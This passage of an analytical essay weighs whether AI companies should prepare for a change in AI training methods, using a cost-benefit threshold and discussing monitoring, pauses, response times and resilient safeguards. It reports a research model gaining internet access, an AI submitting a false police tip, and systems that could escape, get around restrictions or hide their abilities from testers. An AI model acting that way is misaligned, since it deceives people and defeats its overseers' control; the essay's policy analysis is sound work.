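p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c).

With c = 1 and b = 9, preparation is worthwhile if the chance of a break is above 10%. If b is only 0.9, the chance has to be above 53%. Two people who agree on how likely a new paradigm is could therefore still disagree about preparing for it, if only one of them thinks that work on an unknown system can be useful.

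The rough estimates from Lindy's Law were a 38% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within five years, and about a 7% chance of one as important as learning in neural networks. By the same formula, preparing is worthwhile at 38% if b is more than about 1.6 times c, and at 7% if b is more than about 13 times c.

One might reply that b is enormous when human extinction is at stake, so any precaution is worthwhile. But b counts only the harm that the preparation would actually prevent. Suppose the harm is a million times the cost of preparing. If the work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it, then b is

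1,000,000 / 100,000 − 1 = 9

and the threshold is 10%. If the chance is about 1 in 526,000, b is 0.9 and the threshold is 53%. Nobody can tell these two chances apart for research on a system that doesn't exist. The calculation is useful for locating the disagreement, but it can't settle it.

It does suggest an easier way to make progress, which is to reduce c. Some precautions are worth most of their cost even if nothing changes. Suppose a company spends 1 on monitoring its agents' actions and gets back 0.8 by catching ordinary misbehaviour. Its net cost without a break is only 0.2. Even with b at 0.9, the threshold falls to

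0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%.

OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company introduced it to deal with its existing models, but it could stay useful after a change in AI methods, at no extra expense, to the extent that it monitors what models do and doesn't depend on their written reasoning.

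DeepMind's objection is therefore a strong argument against detailed research on a completely unknown system, but a weak one against precautions a company would want anyway. It doesn't apply to preparing for one particular alternative, such as brain-like AGI. Byrnes has a basic model of how people might build that, though the work he bases on it could be wasted if the model is wrong.

### Waiting and reacting quickly

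A company could also save its money and respond once a surprise arrives. This works only if people notice the surprise, decide what to do, stop the dangerous activity and build new protections, all before serious harm occurs.

Stopping seems to be the fastest part. In August 2026, after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also put its largest training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that month that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the training run or test.

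OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after the research model gained internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A 35-second switch is of little use until a company notices that it should press it, and noticing can take weeks. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…*, 2026). The incident did little harm because the tip ended up marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

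The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI's half-hour is a target for its riskiest work, while Anthropic's delay is a real result for a fairly weak model doing something unimportant, and it includes time spent on reporting. Still, the false tip was an odd action by a familiar kind of system, on a website and in plain English, so it should have been much easier to notice than an entirely new kind of failure.

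Two months would be too long if AI research sped up as much as some people expect. The stages in Filan's example begin at three days, and if they kept halving in length, the whole series would take six days.

A change of training method might not set off an alarm. Monitors are designed to detect activity that somebody has defined as worrying, such as a model trying to escape, but a new method that works is good news to the people in charge of it. If the change happens at another company, nobody's internal monitors will report it.

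Companies can write down in advance what would make them stop, but someone still has to decide when that point has come. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy, says the company will "halt further development" at a critical level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. One example is a model that devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. Fortune (2026) reported in July that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. The following month, the company was rewriting the policy. Most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would require such a pause.

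Building new protections is probably the slowest step. OpenAI used its two weeks in August to strengthen its defences and test them with attacks, which is possible when engineers already know roughly what the defences should look like. On Byrnes's two-year timetable, a company that noticed a new method halfway through and took two months to decide would have ten months left, too little time to finish a ten-year research programme.

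General preparation might help even if nobody knows what the protections will be. A company could keep researchers and computers free for an emergency, give a safety team the authority to stop a project, and arrange access for outside experts. People would still have to work out what to build, but they could start sooner.

### Measures that would outlast a change of method

In *Environmental Prospects for the Next Century*, Munn (1987) argued that managers facing surprises need monitoring that gives early warning and institutions that can respond to changes "even when their outline is perceived only dimly". Munn also warned that making a managed system more reliable often makes it less resilient. A company that spent its whole safety budget perfecting monitors for written reasoning could run into this problem, because its defences would improve every year but fail if the models stopped reasoning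 in words.

Participants in the Aspen workshop suggested ways to become more resilient to environmental surprises, such as not relying on a single technology, improving warning systems, and making sure organisations remember what they learned from earlier surprises. They also thought that flexible, open organisations cope better than those run by command and control. They wanted a larger share of research to go to outcomes that most experts consider unlikely.

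Some recent proposals for AI also don't depend on how systems are trained. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what AI systems can do, and it supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Genewein and colleagues recommend quantitatively tracking how far AI has automated AI research. They consider this a modest step that could greatly improve forecasts and perhaps help people steer progress.

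| Measure | Who proposes it | Why it could outlast today's methods | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting what AI systems can do and watching their actions | Shah and Farquhar | It doesn't require knowing how the system learned | The system gets around the restrictions, or nobody understands its actions |
| Rules based on capability, with outside assessment | OpenAI | Assessors test what the finished system can do | The system hides its abilities, or nobody submits it for testing |
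| Tracking the automation of AI research | Genewein and colleagues | It would give warning of any method that AI helps to find | A few people find the method by themselves |
| Early warning, and institutions able to act on unclear evidence | Munn | Nobody has to identify the change first | People watch the wrong indicators |
| Variety in technology and research | Aspen Global Change Institute | A single break is less likely to defeat every defence | Apparently different defences share a weakness |

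Most of these measures require people to know that the new system exists, so they would work much better for a large company that changed its training method than for a small group working in private. For the small group, the best preparation might be safety research that anyone could use, published before it was needed. Byrnes's work on putting social instincts into code is an attempt at this. If his picture of brain-like AGI is right, even a team unknown to regulators could copy the result, but otherwise most of the effort will be wasted.
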